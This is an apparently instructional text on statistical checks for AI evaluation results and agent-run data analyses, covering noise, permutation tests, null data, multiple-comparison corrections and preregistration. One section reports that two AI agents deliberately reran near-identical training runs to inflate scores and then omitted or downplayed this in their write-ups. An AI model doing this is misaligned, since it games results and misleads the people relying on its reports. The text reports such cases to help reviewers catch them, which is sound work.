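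Models catch gross flaws in research designs. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound research proposals, but only 1% after the researchers inserted severe methodological flaws. Subtler flaws are harder to catch. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) undermined experiments from published machine-learning papers with small edits, typically to 2% of the text. Some edits made the evaluation circular. Others removed the only situation in which the method could have helped, so the experiment could no longer show whether it worked.

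Models saw the original and the edited design side by side and had to choose the sounder one. The best models chose correctly in both orders of presentation for about 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. A check by people with graduate training suggested that about 14% of the pairs had no clear flaw, so a perfect score may not be possible. Reviewers usually see only one design, which is harder to judge. When Claude Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

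The models often noticed the flaw and then excused it, for example because it was standard practice or because the design openly disclosed it. On the harder pairs, two models did better when told that one design had a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. This suggests asking a model "Could this result have come out the other way?" rather than "Is this analysis sound?" But every pair in the test contained an edited design, so the results don't show how often such a prompt would cause false alarms. A reviewer can guard against false alarms by having the model write out the result that would contradict the finding and quote the definition that rules it out, which for the flagged answers is one line of the script.

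## Comparing the result with noise and with data that contain no effect

A finding can be due to chance even if it comes from the right file, could have come out either way, and matters to a decision. The reviewer can test for this by calculating how large a difference chance alone would produce, or by rerunning the analysis on data that contain no effect.

### Calculating the noise

In the invented summary, variant A scored 66% and the baseline 62% on a benchmark of 200 questions. If the two scores, p₁ and p₂, came from separate sets of n questions, the standard error of the difference would be

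SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

which here is 4.8 points. The four-point difference is only 0.83 standard errors, so p is about 0.40, and the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 13 points.

Both models answered the same 200 questions, so the reviewer can compare their answers question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. Suppose only variant A was honest on 20 questions and only the baseline was honest on 12. The models agreed on the other 168, so those questions don't indicate which is more honest. If the training had no effect, each of the 32 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The standard error of the eight-question lead is then √32, or 5.7 questions, and p is about 0.16 (0.22 by an exact calculation). The paired test is more sensitive, but the claim that variant A "is more honest" still has too little support.

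*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing two models' results by question and averaging several answers to each question together let researchers detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. It also warns against using leaderboard error bars to judge comparisons. The noise in a paired comparison depends on how often the two models disagree, so a single error bar per model can't be right for every comparison.

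The power of a test is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power to detect a difference of δ, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

questions. For 66% against 62%, that is about 2,250. With 200 questions, the unpaired test would detect a true four-point gain only about 13% of the time. It would also exaggerate the gain whenever it did detect one, because only an observed difference of more than nine points would be significant. A paired test would need about 780 questions if the models kept disagreeing on 16% of them. The *evalci* library does such calculations, and can allow for two models finding the same questions difficult.

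These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 200 questions come from 20 scenarios, with ten questions each. If answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of a score is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the formula gives, and the benchmark is only as informative as 54 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem because it uses several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It cites research by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation software were 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a result reported at p = 0.05 has a correct p-value of about 0.33.

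The models' answers vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly tested models on prompts that they might refuse or comply with, and found that a single attempt misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its words less randomly, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

### Noise from training

Asking the models more questions can't remove the noise from training. Each of variants A to D is a single trained model, and training it again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed affects the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters, and researchers rarely compare several seeds because training is expensive.

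Changing only the random seed can have a large effect on a result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for sets of five models that differed only in the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. An analyst who compared only one model from each end of that range could have attributed the 0.09 difference to something other than the seed.

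Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. "This copy of variant C is more honest than the baseline" is a claim about one model, so only the noise in testing it counts. "Variant C's training makes models more honest" is a claim about a method, so the variation between seeds counts too. Across all ten benchmarks, variant C's gain was 1.1 points with a standard error of about 1.5. If scores also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for the claim about the method is √(1.5² + 3²), or 3.4, and the 95% interval widens from (−1.9 to 4.1) to (−5.5 to 7.7). The 3 points is an assumption, and the developer would have to train variant C several times to measure the actual value.

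### Published gains smaller than the noise

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured two kinds of noise in "agent evolution", in which a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, stored advice or surrounding software and keeps the versions that score higher. The study ran seven such methods a total of 1,030 times. σ is the standard deviation of scores when the same version is retested, and τ is the standard deviation in true quality between independent runs of a method. The variance of a single reported score is σ² + τ².

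They also surveyed 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged over more than one run of the method. To detect a true difference of Δ with 80% power, each method needs

N = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

runs. For 3.4 points, that means about 5 runs per method on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line. With one run each, the best of four methods came out on top only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, where guessing would get 25%. The other three benchmarks did better, at 51% to 73%.

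Noise also distorted the methods' selections and scores. When Zeng and colleagues chose between pairs of candidate versions by a single test run, they picked the better one 49.7% of the time. Over several rounds on Terminal-Bench, two methods' own recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but careful retesting of the same versions showed changes of −3.2 to +0.4 points. Keeping the highest-scoring version favors lucky scores, so an agent's log of steady improvement is weak evidence that anything improved.

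Some published gains were 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. Most of these came from shortcuts in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. Adding a single instruction typically reproduced 90% of the gain. Repairing the scoring reduced the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. The original results would have passed a significance test because the scores really had risen.

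*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wasted time because of noise in its test scores. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to choose training examples that would make a small model better at following formatting instructions. It tested its early attempts on 50 prompts. The untrained model scored 0.48, and the agent's second attempt scored 0.52, a difference of two prompts. By its own later account, the agent then spent six rounds, each with at least 20 minutes of training, trying to match or beat 0.52.

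The standard error of a score on 50 prompts is about 0.07, so the difference was well within the noise. The agent eventually switched to all 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to 0.021, and found that training had made the model worse. Its best result, from training on eight examples, only matched the untrained model. If the agent had stopped at round two and reported an improvement from 0.48 to 0.52, both numbers would have matched its logs.

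A write-up can also hide noise by reporting only the best run. Li and colleagues ran seven models three times on each of 36 research tasks. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart when scored on the average of their runs, but only 0.122 apart when scored on their best runs. Scoring by the best run favours models whose results vary widely, so a reviewer should ask for the average and the number of runs.

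### The permutation test

Sometimes there is no simple formula for the noise, as when Zeng and colleagues tested whether generating more candidates produced better ones. The estimated success rate of the best candidate for each task rose from 49.2% with one candidate to 61.8% with 100. But the best of 100 noisy scores is high even if all the candidates are equally good. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for 100 identical candidates. The result for the real candidates was only 3.3 to 3.4 points higher, so most of the 12.6-point rise was due to chance.

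A permutation test makes the same kind of comparison by shuffling the data. Suppose an agent reports that variant B's longer answers are more honest, because length and honesty grade have a correlation of 0.14 across 200 answers. The reviewer can test this as follows:

1. Keep the 200 lengths in place and shuffle the 200 grades among them at random. Any link between length and grade is now accidental.
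2. Calculate the correlation in the shuffled data.
3. Repeat until there are 999 shuffled correlations.
4. Count those at least as far from zero as 0.14, in either direction. Suppose there are 40.
5. Calculate p = (40 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 41/1000 = 0.041.

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real data as one of the 1,000 arrangements. Without this, a result that beat every shuffle would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. Another 999 shuffles might well give 0.03 or 0.05, so it is worth running 10,000 when the result is this close to a threshold. If the agent tried several measures of length and reported the best, the reviewer must repeat that search on every shuffle.

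The conclusion also depends on what the reviewer shuffles:

| What the reviewer shuffles | What this destroys | What this preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Grades among all 200 answers | Any link between length and grade | The overall spread of lengths and of grades |
| Grades among answers on the same topic | The link within each topic | Differences between topics |
| The labels "variant A" and "baseline" within each question | Any consistent difference between the models | The difficulty of each question |
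| Every column of a table, separately | Every relationship, including those among background variables | The values in each column |

A shuffle is the wrong null if it destroys something other than the claimed effect that could have produced the result. Suppose medical questions get long, honest answers and questions about the model itself get short, evasive ones. Shuffling across all 200 answers would give a small p-value even if length made no difference within either topic. Shuffling within topics tests whether length matters within a topic, which is the more interesting claim. Similarly, shuffling the days of a time series removes any trend, so two unrelated measures that both drift upwards for a month will look closely related compared with shuffled days.

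Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and its null can come from networks with randomized weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying an explanation method to such networks as well as to the real one. (The title refers to a well-known demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity.) A score measures how well each explanation fits its network, and the p-value comes from the same formula with the added ones. If the method explains random networks equally well, its explanation of the real one deserves little trust. This test is easy to pass, though, because a trained network differs from a random one in many ways. An explanation can score higher than those of the random networks and still be wrong.

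### Rerunning the agent on shuffled data

A permutation test checks one calculation, but an agent also chooses the calculation, reads the output and decides what to conclude. To test those steps too, the reviewer has to give the agent shuffled data and have it repeat the whole analysis.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, from UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research, makes this comparison using GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). To create the null data, the researchers shuffled every column separately. They also made five kinds of change that shouldn't affect a competent analyst: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic ones, swapping the column names, opening the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes, and opening it with a strong belief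 that the answer was no. They ran each change 20 times on the real data and 20 times on the null data, which gave 100 answers for each version of a dataset.

The Yes check asks whether the agent's average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the 100 answers, with repeats allowed, and calculated the p-value from the share of samples that averaged 50 or less. The Overlap check asks whether the agent answers differently on real and null data. If f_real and f_null are smoothed histograms of the two sets of answers, each with a total area of 1, then

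overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

The overlap is the area that the two curves share. It is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passed if its overlap was below 0.2.

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, null data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
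| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
| Are darker-skinned footballers shown more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
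| Do group size and location decide contests between monkeys? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout help dyslexic readers? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's social learning vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

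The researchers conclude that a "yes" was not well supported on six of the 11 datasets. The agent was not necessarily wrong on all six, because on the five that failed both checks it leaned clearly towards "no", which may well be correct. Relying on a single run is risky, however, because the agent answered "yes" at least once on every dataset.

The schools dataset is the only one where the agent leaned towards "yes" and failed a check. The agent's average answers on real and null data were further apart for schools than for mortgages, which passed. Schools failed because the answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 20 points. It would have passed with a threshold of 0.3. The result is better read as a sign that the agent's answer was unstable than as proof that the agent did not distinguish the data from noise.

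Passing both checks can show that the agent responded to a pattern, but not that it explained the pattern correctly. Shuffling every column also removes the links among background variables, such as between a district's income and its class sizes. An agent that mistakes the effect of income for the effect of class size will therefore still answer differently on real and shuffled data.

They also don't show that an effect is large enough to matter. The researchers tried a second kind of null data, in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome. The footballer and mortgage datasets no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer "yes" on the null data too.

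A reviewer could easily diagnose some of the agent's strong answers on fully shuffled data from its explanations, but not from the scores alone. On the question about affairs, the agent found rates of 25.7% without children and 24.7% with them, and its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but it wrote that the data "provide evidence" of a link and answered 80. On the chimpanzee data, it found no significant effect of age or help, but one of its models gave p = 0.012 for sex, and it answered with a weak yes of 60.

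Asking an agent how sure it is doesn't replace the reruns. A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual share, at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on null data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70.

For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs were enough to settle the result. The mortgage dataset needed about 100. For the schools dataset, samples of fewer than about 50 runs matched the full set's result less than half the time. Using only two or three runs can produce a misleadingly small p-value. If all of them happen to come out above 50, every random sample drawn from them does too, and the Yes check gives a p-value of about 0.0001 whatever the truth.

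An agent that always answers "no" would pass every test on null data, so the reviewer should also test agents on data with a known effect. The Berkeley and Microsoft researchers added simulated effects of increasing strength, and the agent's answers generally rose. They fell on the questions about affairs and page layout, because the pattern in those data was opposite to the direction in the question. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) pairs faulty biological datasets with clean ones under identical instructions, and agents lost points for rejecting sound data as well as for missing faults.

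Evaluations of language models also allow a much simpler null comparison, between two samples from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test. In the invented experiment, the developer could run the unchanged baseline twice, label one run "variant E", and give both runs to the agent. Any training effect the agent reports for variant E would be false.

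### Removing or reversing the evidence

An agent that already knows the expected answer can write a correct finding without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made three altered versions of each dataset. One kept the evidence but changed the order of the cells and genes, one removed the evidence for the right answer, and one reversed that evidence so that the data supported another option. They confirmed that each change had worked by recalculating a statistic they had chosen in advance.

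One question was which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". When they swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a muscle gene, only five of 16 runs by various agents switched to PAX7, though all 16 had been right on the original data.

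Across the 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% without it. When the evidence was missing, they reported that the data couldn't be used to answer the question in only 35% of runs, and in most of those they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence pointed to another option, they chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Zhang and Li count an answer as grounded in the evidence if it is correct on the original data, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. Only 41% of answers met this standard.

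The figure is low partly because the agents had to pick an option, and someone who knows the other three genes can reach PECAM1 by elimination. When Zhang and Li offered "the provided data are insufficient" as an option, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often on data without the evidence. An analyst can also reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but a careful one would mention the contradiction, and most runs that kept the original answer did not.

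Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. With the codes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

Names mattered much less in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. All five changes together, including the generic column names, explained only about 2.5% of the variation in the agent's answers. Few people could guess from memory how a particular set of monkey contests turned out, whereas PECAM1 is a textbook marker. The risk is probably greatest when a finding matches what a model would predict from its training data.

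A reviewer can borrow both methods. In the invented experiment, the model names can bias a summary because a reader expects a variant trained for honesty to beat an untrained baseline. The reviewer can swap the labels "variant C" and "baseline" throughout the results and ask for a new summary in a fresh session. The baseline now leads by ten points on benchmark 7, so if the agent still reports that training improved the score on that benchmark, it did not get that finding from the table. The reviewer can avoid the problem by replacing the model names with neutral codes before the agent first sees the results, and someone else can restore the names once the findings are written.

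## Counting the comparisons and testing on fresh data

Variant C's ten-point gain on benchmark 7 has p = 0.03, but the agent picked it from 40 comparisons. If none of the four training methods had any effect, an analyst who made all 40 would still expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 results with p below 0.05. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. (They aren't quite independent, because all four variants share one baseline. The expected number is still two, but the 87% would be somewhat lower.)

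Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other 37 lie fairly evenly between 0.05 and 1. Variant C's result has the largest difference but only the third-smallest p-value, because the other two come from easier benchmarks, where scores are close to 100% and therefore vary less. For example, a rise from 90% to 97% on 200 questions has a p-value of 0.004. With no real effects, 40 independent comparisons would produce three or more p-values below 0.05 about a third of the time, so these three results are weak evidence of a pattern.

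### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A multiplicity correction makes the standard of evidence stricter to account for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by that number, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The smallest p-value, 0.004, is more than three times this threshold, so none of the comparisons passes.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here the smallest p-value exceeds 0.05/40, so none of the 40 comparisons is significant after correction.

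The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × 0.05/40. The first three thresholds are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375. The method finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here no p-value meets its threshold, so the method accepts none of the results.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. For Benjamini–Hochberg, *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have consistent preferences, gives the formula

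q₍ᵢ₎ = min over j ≥ i of (p₍ⱼ₎ × M / j)

where M is the number of tests and p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest p-value. The three methods give:

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.012 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.03 (variant C) | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of reporting even one false positive. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. At a 5% rate, a list of 20 findings would contain about one false positive on average, though a particular list could contain more.

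The difference matters when several results are strong. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, only the first would be significant under Bonferroni or Holm, while all three would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

Holm is the better choice when a single false positive would do serious harm, such as when a finding decides which model to release. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer results. Bonferroni is still useful to a reader who knows only one p-value and the number of comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of leads that somebody will retest. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how software interfaces affect AI agents, uses Holm for its seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for secondary comparisons on individual models.

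Every correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 200 questions per benchmark, variant C would need a gain of about 15 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, compared with about nine for a single planned comparison. Making fewer comparisons is often better. Comparing each variant's score across all ten benchmarks would take four tests on 2,000 questions each, and a gain of about four points would be enough.

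A result that loses significance after correction also doesn't show that an effect is absent. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and task for signs of hidden reasoning. Seven were significant before the Holm correction and six after it. The one that lost significance was a control task where the expected result was close to zero, but the paper warns that this loss doesn't establish that the value was zero.

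### Which comparisons count

The set of comparisons that a correction covers is called a family, and the choice of family can determine which results pass. Suppose the agent treats each benchmark as a separate family of four comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the results with p-values of 0.004 and 0.012 both pass. The agent could truthfully write that they "survived correction for multiple comparisons", but with ten such families and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

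The family should include every comparison that could have supported the claim. Any of the 40 could have supported "Our honesty training works", so all 40 belong in the same family. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that it pools 42 exploratory tests across three models in one Benjamini–Hochberg correction and handles the hypotheses from its advance plan separately. A reviewer can check a statement like that against the plan.

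An agent that chooses its family of comparisons after seeing the data cannot reliably correct for that choice. Even if it ran only one test, on variant C and benchmark 7, the right count is at least 40 comparisons, because it would have tested whichever result stood out. The count must also include the other measures, subgroups and exclusions the agent would have tried if the first table had shown nothing interesting, and nobody can list all of those afterwards.

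In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise, and asked Claude Code whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent said it had searched "all pairwise correlations and group comparisons". Its main finding was that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons, the agent had to estimate how many. It corrected for about 25 tests, got an adjusted p-value of 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

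The agent could make the correction but didn't until challenged. Its count may also have been too low, since 11 variables form 55 pairs. Correcting for 55 comparisons wouldn't have changed the conclusion here, but it could matter for a stronger result.

Kucharski then gave the same data to a second agent in a fresh session, and it reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). This result would survive a Bonferroni correction for 55 comparisons (adjusted p = 0.0055), which would be surprising if all 55 were sound tests on noise. The second agent may have run many more tests or used one that didn't suit the data, or the result may just be chance. The first agent had called p = 0.019 the strongest result in the same data, so the two agents must have made different comparisons or used different tests. A reviewer should therefore count the comparisons in the trace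 instead of accepting the agent's own total.

Counting comparisons can also overstate the risk of a false positive, because ten nearly identical analyses don't give ten independent chances of one. Rerunning the whole agent on null data can measure the effect of its search without counting comparisons. The other solution is to test the finding on data the agent didn't use in its search.

### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

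He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much the order of events matters. They used real database records, such as customers' purchases and reviews, and assigned people at random to a treatment that did nothing. A language model then had ten rounds to improve the analysis by choosing which facts about people's past behaviour to control for. After each round, it saw the estimated effect and the p-value. Finally, it had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant.

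Eleven models each analysed 240 such experiments in two ways. In one, the model could use all the data in every round and choose which analysis to report. In the other, called "Lock Before Reveal", the data arrived in ten batches, and the model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. Those results then counted permanently towards the final estimate, and the model could use them to improve its analysis of later batches only.

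| Procedure | False positives, by model | All models together |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the complete data | 9.6% to 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Fixing the analysis before each batch | 5.4% to 7.9% | 6.8% |
| The model's first analysis, with no search | (not listed) | 7.5% |

The researchers then used the complete data to rerun the analyses that the models had proposed under the batch rule, and reported the most significant one. False positives rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The analyses were the same, so the rule had worked by controlling when the models chose them.

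Searching raised the false-positive rate less than the comparison with 5% suggests. The first analysis, which involved no search, already had a rate of 7.5%, so searching raised it by about half. Ten independent attempts would have raised it to about 54%. The models could change only the control variables, which usually changes an estimate slightly. In the test by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents could also choose the outcome, the date and the group of people, and false positives were far more common.

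The batch rule requires data the agent hasn't seen and a question that stays the same throughout. An agent could refine how it measures variant C's effect on overall honesty, but it couldn't switch to benchmark 7 halfway through and count the earlier batches as evidence.

### Held-out data

Held-out data are data the analyst could not see while choosing the analysis. In the simplest design, the agent explores one part of the data, writes down a single claim, and tests it once on the rest. Because the agent makes only one comparison on the held-out part, the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05 applies, however long it searched the first part.

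Searching on some of the data and estimating on the rest makes the estimate less precise. He and colleagues also tried this, using three of their ten batches to search and the other seven to estimate the effect. Losing three batches would by itself widen a confidence interval by about 20% (1/√0.7). Better control variables offset most of that widening, but the intervals were still 2% to 7% wider than with all the data and no control variables. Under the batch rule, their full agent produced intervals 13% to 17% narrower than with no control variables, because every batch counted towards the estimate.

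In the invented experiment, the developer can write new questions of the same kind as those in benchmark 7. A test with another 200 would detect a true ten-point gain only about 56% of the time. The true gain is probably smaller than ten points, because the largest of 40 differences tends to be an overestimate. The developer needs about 1,450 new questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

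The held-out data should be stored where the agent cannot read them before the test. They are also fresh for only one test. If the claim fails and the agent revises it and tests it again on the same questions, the agent is back to searching for a finding. Fresh data also guard only against chance. If the grading model gives higher grades to longer answers, it will do so on the new questions too.

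### The best of many training runs

A finding can also fail because somebody chose among models rather than among analyses. In InnovationEval, the case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training, and gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that both agents struggled to make progress and began to repeat near-identical training runs, so that random variation would make a useless method look better.

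The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both knew their reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

Epoch compared the agents' methods with a published human method that the agents had not seen. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, or 15% once Epoch allowed for slower training and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method. The comparison covers two agents on one task, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

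Selecting the best run can add a lot to a score. Suppose variant C's honesty score varies across random training seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten runs will then typically score about 4.6 points above the average run, even though the method is the same in all ten. A multiplicity correction that counts only benchmarks would not account for this, because the hidden comparisons are between training runs.

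Testing the winning model on new questions would remove the effect of lucky answers to the old ones, but not the effect of a lucky random seed. To support a claim about the method, the developer has to train several new models with new seeds and report their average score. The reviewer should also compare the number of training runs in the logs with the number in the write-up.

### Preregistration

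A test on held-out data works only if the claim stays fixed, and a preregistered plan lets other people check that it did. For variant C, the plan might read: "We will compare variant C with the baseline on 1,450 new questions of the same kind as benchmark 7, using the same grading model, grading prompt and cut-off of 5. We will report an improvement only if the 95% interval for the difference lies above zero, and we will publish the result either way."

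*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for preregistering experiments on language models. Researchers specify the exact model versions, complete prompts, settings such as temperature, main outcome, statistical test, decision rule, and how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, since they may have chosen the registered prompt because it gave the expected result.

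These details can reverse a conclusion. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran the experiment in 2,430 versions that differed in the model, the prompt, the question and the handling of outliers, among other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence of a robust finding.

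Preregistration takes time and limits flexibility, and it prevents less cherry-picking in studies of AI than in studies of people. Researchers can secretly run a prompt 1,000 times for a few cents, keep the version that works and then register it, which they couldn't do with 1,000 volunteers. A timestamp proves only that the plan existed on that date. The plan is more convincing if it was registered before the data existed, so the questions for variant C should be new.

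When the data already exist, a reviewer can ask for a weaker protection, in which one agent writes the analysis plan from the column names and descriptions alone and another carries it out. The first agent then can't tailor the plan to the results, as long as they weren't in its prompt and the dataset wasn't in its training data.

### When a model labels the data

Language models increasingly produce data as well as analyse it, for example by labelling texts as hostile or friendly. The choice of labelling model and prompt is then another source of hidden comparisons. In the invented experiment, a grading model supplies every honesty grade. If the agent tried three grading models with four prompts each, it would have 12 versions of each of the 40 comparisons, or 480 in total.

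In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none in the original labels. At least one combination reversed the direction of the effect in 68.3% of the cases with a true difference.

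Even careful researchers using the best models in the study would reach wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding one that doesn't exist. Differences in the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so refining the prompt offers little protection. The models are now old, and the original labels are an imperfect standard because a non-significant result based on them may miss a real effect.

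Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. A sample that small will miss many real effects. But if a surprising finding depends on a model's labels, a reviewer can have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, then check whether the effect has the same direction.

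*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to get fresh labels from the same texts. The researcher registers the prompt, settings, analysis and a list of eligible model families, then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet at registration, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it. In the paper's sample of releases, the average wait was about two weeks.

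The researchers tested the idea on 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was presumably always no. In the other, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the second day should have been the right answer half the time. A combination counted as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When the researchers tried each hack on the next model, it failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs. In their preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed on the new model.

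The food-log result is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only 100 pairs of logs, so a model guessing at random would score 53% or higher about 31% of the time. If every hack had been a lucky guess, about 69% would have failed on the next model, which is close to the observed 73%. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Regression to the mean could explain most of the failures, even if the models respond to the prompts in the same way.

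The protocol is still useful because a fresh test should eliminate lucky results. It also detected simulated real effects about as often as repeating the measurement with the same model did. But if a prompt biases all models in the same direction, the next model will repeat the error.

### Gathering evidence one test at a time

A fixed plan is awkward when each experiment suggests the next. With e-values, unlike ordinary p-values, an analyst can keep testing until the result is significant. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, so large values are evidence of an effect. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that there is an effect. If there is none, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%, however long the gambler plays.

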